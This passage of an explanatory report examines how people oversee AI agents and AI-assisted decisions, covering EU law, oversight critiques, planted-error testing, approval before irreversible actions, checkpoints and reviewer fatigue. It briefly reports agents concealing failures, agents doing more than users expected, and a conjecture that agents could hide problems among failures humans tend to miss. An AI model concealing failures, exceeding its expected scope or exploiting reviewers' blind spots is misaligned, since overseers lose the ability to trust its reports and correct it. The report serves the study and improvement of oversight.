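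The first arrangement comes closest to what the law requires, because the recruiter can disregard the AI by making a different choice. That works only if they have enough time and information to reach their own view. The second makes it easier for them to spot mistakes. It would probably satisfy Article 22 too if the agent held every rejection until the recruiter had considered the applicant, but the company would then save much less time than it had hoped.

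The third arrangement makes the recruiter's job hardest. People find it difficult to notice what is missing, such as an applicant who isn't on the shortlist, and the recruiter has no criteria of their own to compare with the AI's.

In all three, the recruiter must be able to judge an application without help. A recruiter who hasn't read one closely for years could have all the powers in Article 14 but not know when to use them.

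### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require such oversight. It argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty tools seem acceptable. A government agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, without fixing the tool.

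Whether a weak check does harm in this way depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people and officials catch 40 of the errors, leaving 60. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the rule has spared 40 people a wrong refusal. But if the agency adopted the tool only because the promise of oversight made it acceptable, and officials working alone would have wrongly refused 50, the rule has led to 10 more wrong refusals. The experiments on detection support Green's first point fairly well, but they can't measure how often agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected.

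Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead. Article 14 of the AI Act requires less, although oversight is only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The EDPS comes closer to Green's position, holding that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is badly designed and should not go into use until the problems are fixed.

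Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about what happens to the overseer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the person protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to take manual control of a plane designed to fly itself most of the time.

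Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use agents. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent and it would ask permission before important actions. If the agent does something harmful that the user approved, the user is easy to blame, even if the permission request didn't give them enough information to refuse.

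One reply is that a responsible person is useful even if they rarely spot errors unprompted. A rejected applicant who knows that the AI overlooked a qualification can tell a recruiter who has the power to reverse the decision, so the recruiter doesn't have to find the error among 500 applications. In OQ's case, neither company would both explain the score and take responsibility for it. But appeals help only people who know that something went wrong and have the time to pursue it.

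The law can also place the duty on whoever has the power to fix the problem. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, and the SCHUFA judgment made the company that calculated the score answerable for it. Deployers must assign competent overseers, as LexBlog notes, and an employer that turns a general-purpose agent into a tool for sifting CVs may also take on the provider's duties. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations obtain access to its logs and the right to an independent assessment, because a vendor may be less willing to help after an accident.

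This only partly answers Elish. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 prevents an employer from blaming the recruiter for a mistake that the workload made almost inevitable. The EDPS checklist calls for finding the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat, but it is voluntary. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in the organisation.

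### The UK's proposal for an international agreement

The UK government wants countries to agree on human control of AI more generally. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

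The first guardrail covers both parts of oversight, noticing an error and being able to act on it. The announcement doesn't specify who should notice errors or how reliably, and Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, not a recruiter working from a ranked list. The AI Security Institute may provide more detail in the proposed international standards it is due to publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

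## Which measures help people hand work over and still catch errors?

In experiments, people caught more errors after briefly taking a task back from a machine, and planted errors helped them spot rare targets. Most of that evidence comes from flight simulators and visual searches, not from work with AI agents. Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo makes sense given the harm errors can do, but the studies so far mostly measure what people want, not how many errors they catch. There is even less evidence for better displays, job rotation and practice without AI. Every measure also takes some of the time that handing work over was meant to save.

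### Taking the task back for ten minutes

Adaptive allocation means moving a task between a person and a machine during the work. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested it in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. After 40 minutes, one group monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes and then handed the job back to the system. In another group, only people who had been missing too many faults did this, and a control group never did.

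Both groups that took the job back caught significantly more faults afterwards. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) appears to include an early account of the same experiment, with 18 participants who weren't pilots. The detection rate of those who took the job back rose from about 35% to about 62%, while the control group caught roughly 30% in the ten minutes after the change. People who monitored the engines by hand in an earlier experiment caught over 75%, so the manual period closed much of the gap. Ten minutes is too short to learn much, which suggests that the manual period restored people's attention and not their skill.

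The benefit of the manual spell, which took up 11% of the 90 minutes, faded over the remaining 40. In a follow-up experiment, a second manual spell half an hour after the first helped sustain it. Experienced pilots benefited too. Switching more often isn't necessarily better. In preliminary results, when people moved a steering task back and forth three to ten times in 20 minutes, performance was worse with more switches.

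Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a modest improvement in how people noticed and handled failures (effect size about 0.30, 95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.55). None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term, and only two tested people on manual work afterwards, with mixed results.

Taking work back probably suits cases where a person plans and an AI executes, because the planner can easily do some of the steps. The engineer could book every tenth trip by hand. A doctor who repairs AI drafts could write some replies from scratch, and a radiologist who gets AI suggestions could read some scans without them. These examples are extrapolated from aviation. The participants in the simulator knew what an engine fault looked like, but an agent's mistake can take almost any form.

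### Planting known errors

Airports have long planted fake threats for baggage screeners to find. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that the image was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without it. The airport can then measure each screener's detection rate, and screeners see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

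Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software planted an image in 2.9% of bags. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The scores are therefore useful, even though the planted images don't always look realistic.

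It takes many planted images to score one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. The number of images needed for a reliability of r follows from a standard formula:

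images needed = 100 × [r / (1 − r)] / [0.7 / 0.3]

This gives about 170 images for 0.8 and about 390 for 0.9. If an office planted errors at the airport's rate, someone who reviews 20 AI drafts a day would need 172 working days to see even 100 of those errors. Most offices could therefore measure a team's detection rate but not an individual's. If ten reviewers together catch 80 of 200 planted errors, their detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

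The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also helps to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 12 real errors and catch 40% of the planted ones, the work probably contained about 30 real errors, so about 18 remain. This works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find.

Making planted errors realistic takes effort. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the test was useless for comparing good models. Making better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A company that tests its staff by planting only spelling mistakes and wrong totals would overestimate how well they notice omissions.

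### Do planted errors make people more alert?

Experiments disagree on whether planted errors help people catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search 250 displays for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets or feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250, with no significant rise in false alarms. However, they had more displays to search and took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

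In later experiments, people mostly improved at finding targets that looked like the planted ones. If this applies to documents, planting misspelt drug names would do little to help doctors notice that a draft has left out an urgent warning.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested two systems that gave people the same number of images. In one, two people read every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and also saw many planted targets. With simulated tumours, planting led to more hits but also more false alarms, so people were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against trying planted targets in clinics. The experiments were small and used volunteers, not radiologists, but they suggest that a second reader may be just as good a use of the time.

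Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people check current AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. The study did not test whether seeing planted errors made the experts more alert.

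*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and measure how many get past both their automatic monitors and their staff. That would show how well the whole system works, including the cases that never reach a person.

Planted errors best suit AI suggestions and drafts, which have no effect until a person accepts them. They are riskier with an agent that takes actions, because a wrong date planted in a real booking would cost money if the person checking it missed the error. A company would need to plant such errors in a test environment or have software remove them before the agent acts.

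### Asking only before actions that are hard to undo

The cost formula shows why approval should depend on how easily someone can undo an action. If an undetected mistake can be fixed with a two-minute cancellation, reading an approval prompt is rarely worthwhile. The trip to Turin involves several kinds of action.

| Action | What it takes to undo | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Nothing | None |
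| Book a hotel with free cancellation | A cancellation before the deadline | A spending limit and a report afterwards |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | The money is gone | Approval before payment |
| E-mail the client to change the time | A second e-mail, after the client has read the first | Approval after seeing the full text |

An undo button can give false confidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on one computer doesn't withdraw a program that has already gone out to users, and that cancelling an agent's action doesn't delete data it has already copied. It recommends judging an undo by how well it reverses the consequences, and requiring more review before actions that are harder to repair.

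*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets out what a company needs before it can claim that an action is reversible. It needs a record of how things were before the action, permission to restore them and a recovery method that it has tested. It must also protect any work done since, and the action must have had no irreversible effects elsewhere. A hotel booking with free cancellation would fail the last condition if the agent had already told the client where to send a taxi.

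Sorting actions this way doesn't always reduce the number of prompts. When *Can You Undo It?* replayed recorded actions, a rule that considered what an action might expose covered more of the risky ones but also required slightly more approvals of harmless ones. The time saved depends on how many actions a person is already asked to approve. Someone asked to approve every action should see far fewer prompts, since only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but someone asked to approve almost none will see more.

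Users also seem to care about reversibility. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for several tasks. They trusted it much less, and wanted to approve its actions much more, when it sent an e-mail without asking than when it identified an important file that they could check themselves. All 20 complained that it hadn't asked before sending the e-mail, and 18 wanted a preview. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also considered reversibility when granting permissions. Several described agents that did more than expected without leaving the permitted workspace, so limiting where an agent can work doesn't establish what it should do there.

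These studies measured preferences and trust, so they don't show that people would make good use of prompts that appeared less often. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Fewer prompts may prevent some fatigue, but the remaining ones also have to show the details that matter, such as the full e-mail or the flight's destination.

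This measure suits agents that carry out a plan, no matter who wrote the plan. It adds little when an AI only makes suggestions, because nothing happens until the person acts.

### Checking at a few chosen points

A person can also check an agent at a few important moments and let it work undisturbed in between. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent show its plan before any consequential action and ask for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. It also recommends letting the user pause the agent or take over.

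Suppose the agent booking the trip sends forty prompts and the engineer spends ten seconds on each, for a total of nearly seven minutes. In six minutes, they could instead make three two-minute checks:

- before the search, that the agent has the right city, date and budget
- before payment, that the whole itinerary fits together
- after payment, that the confirmations match the itinerary

The check before payment can catch a mistake from any earlier step if it shows the results of those steps. A check after the agent finishes a whole unit of work can do the same, because the person can see how the changes fit together.

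The closest experimental support comes from the simulated trip to Japan, where people who saw the agent's chosen route before it booked anything did better than those who didn't. But they reviewed every action, so the experiment doesn't show that a few well-chosen checks would do as well. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations based on public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use. It describes one carefully designed set of checkpoints, but the developers never tested whether analysts caught errors at them.

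Checkpoints work whether a person or the AI wrote the plan that the AI carries out. If the AI wrote it, the early check on the goal is especially valuable, because the person has no plan of their own to compare with the result.

### Showing what changed and what the agent left undone

A useful report on the Turin trip might record that the agent booked a hotel near the plant because the meeting is there, and that it hasn't booked a return flight because the refundable fares sold out. The unbooked flight is the most important item to report, because people rarely notice omissions without help. A full log of the agent's searches would contain the same information, but the engineer would probably not find it.

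*Let the Agent Do It?* also concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It suggests that developers should highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour, and the files and services the agent used.

Highlighting has some experimental support. It helped translators correct more planted errors, although several found it distracting. None of the studies described here includes a comparable test of a display that lists unfinished steps.

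An agent's report can also be unreliable, because agents sometimes conceal failures and can't list a skipped step they haven't detected. It would be safer to have an ordinary program compare the plan with the booking confirmations and show anything missing. Someone has to build that program, but the check then takes the engineer seconds.

This approach works best when a person wrote the plan, since the plan specifies what the report should contain. When an AI writes a draft, software can mark where it differs from its source. An AI that makes suggestions can state which options it didn't search, such as flights to nearby airports.

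### Rotation, breaks and practice

The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study changed positions about every 20 minutes, so nobody looked at X-rays for hours at a time. *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. This suggests that a break after two hours comes much too late.

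Rotating reviewers is harder to organise when they oversee AI agents. A baggage screener can start with the next bag, but someone who takes over a half-finished job has to find out what the agent has already done. If that takes three minutes in every 20, it uses 15% of the reviewer's time. A company would do better to switch reviewers when a job ends than in the middle of one.

Breaks can at best restore the attention a person started with. Even if fatigue caused the entire drop in detection among Anthropic's testers, perfectly timed breaks would only have kept their detection rate at its early level of about 17%.

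Protected practice addresses the slower loss of skill. Suppose the engineer's detection rate would fall from 50% to 30% without practice. In the earlier trip example, keeping it at 50% saves 11.4 minutes per trip. An engineer who books every tenth trip by hand would save about 100 minutes on the other nine, so the practice is worthwhile if booking by hand takes an hour. This assumes that one trip in ten is enough practice, and Johnson's review found almost no evidence on that point.

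Training people to recognise fatigue takes little time, but its benefit is uncertain. Someone may notice they are tired but carry on because thirty requests are waiting. Training is more likely to help if the person can stop without penalty and someone else can take over.

Breaks and rotation suit any arrangement that involves long periods of checking. Practice matters most when the AI does the planning or drafting, because the person no longer does the work that taught them what mistakes look like.

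### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say long use of AI damages the attention, judgement and knowledge that oversight requires, and that current agents make this worse. They propose that developers and employers combine six groups of remedies.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own view before seeing the AI's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
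| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant errors, or watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | People regularly work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading |
| Workload and scheduling | Employers enforce breaks, rotate staff and split long jobs into shifts |
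| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from approving the work and don't have to meet output targets |

The paper has no new experiment. It draws on solid research showing that people monitor automation poorly and rely on it too much. Its evidence of lasting harm from AI is weaker, and includes blog posts, a Reddit post and an early study. The study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but it didn't examine people supervising an agent.

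The claim that overseeing an agent does lasting damage is therefore an inference. Attention fades during a long session, but in the flight simulator ten minutes of manual work restored much of it. Research on skill loss mostly concerns people who stopped doing a task. A reviewer who checks an agent's work in the morning and does similar work by hand in the afternoon may lose very little skill. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that agents could learn which kinds of failure people tend to miss and hide problems among them, but they don't test this.

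One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine gives people pages to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise and follow as they happen. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as new users, which is some evidence of adaptation. It doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows what share of the agent's errors they catch.

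Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. It could also backfire: if an employer flags anyone who approves a request in under ten seconds, people may learn to wait eleven seconds before clicking. Planted errors are harder to game this way because the reviewer has to find them. Breaks and rotation work even when a tired reviewer doesn't realise they need them.

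### What people want to hand over

A measure is also more likely to last if people accept it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 imagined uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person rated one use per area on a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (it should do all of it). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Across all areas, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 15% of cases.

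People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People wanted less automation if they worried that it would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no significant difference after these adjustments.

In written answers, many people wanted the AI to do most of a task but leave important decisions to them. One wanted an agent to find an appointment time but "ask for my approval before confirming". Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and show proof. These requests correspond to two oversight measures, approval before commitments and reports of completed work. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, and the question went only to people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

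People may want arrangements that perform poorly. A quarter of the responses on communication favoured leaving the whole task to the AI, but a sent message is one of the hardest things to undo, and the students who saw an agent send one were unhappy. Trust is also a poor guide to performance. In the experiment on AI-written plans, participants trusted faulty plans as often as correct ones. The survey's respondents trusted a human–AI team more than an AI alone (3.43 against 3.02 out of 5), but in pooled experiments such teams usually did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

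Wheeler and colleagues asked about imagined agents, and 88% of respondents considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People might choose differently after a real agent books the wrong hotel. Some of the respondents' reasons for keeping a task have nothing to do with errors. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday may reasonably keep doing it even if an agent would plan a better one.
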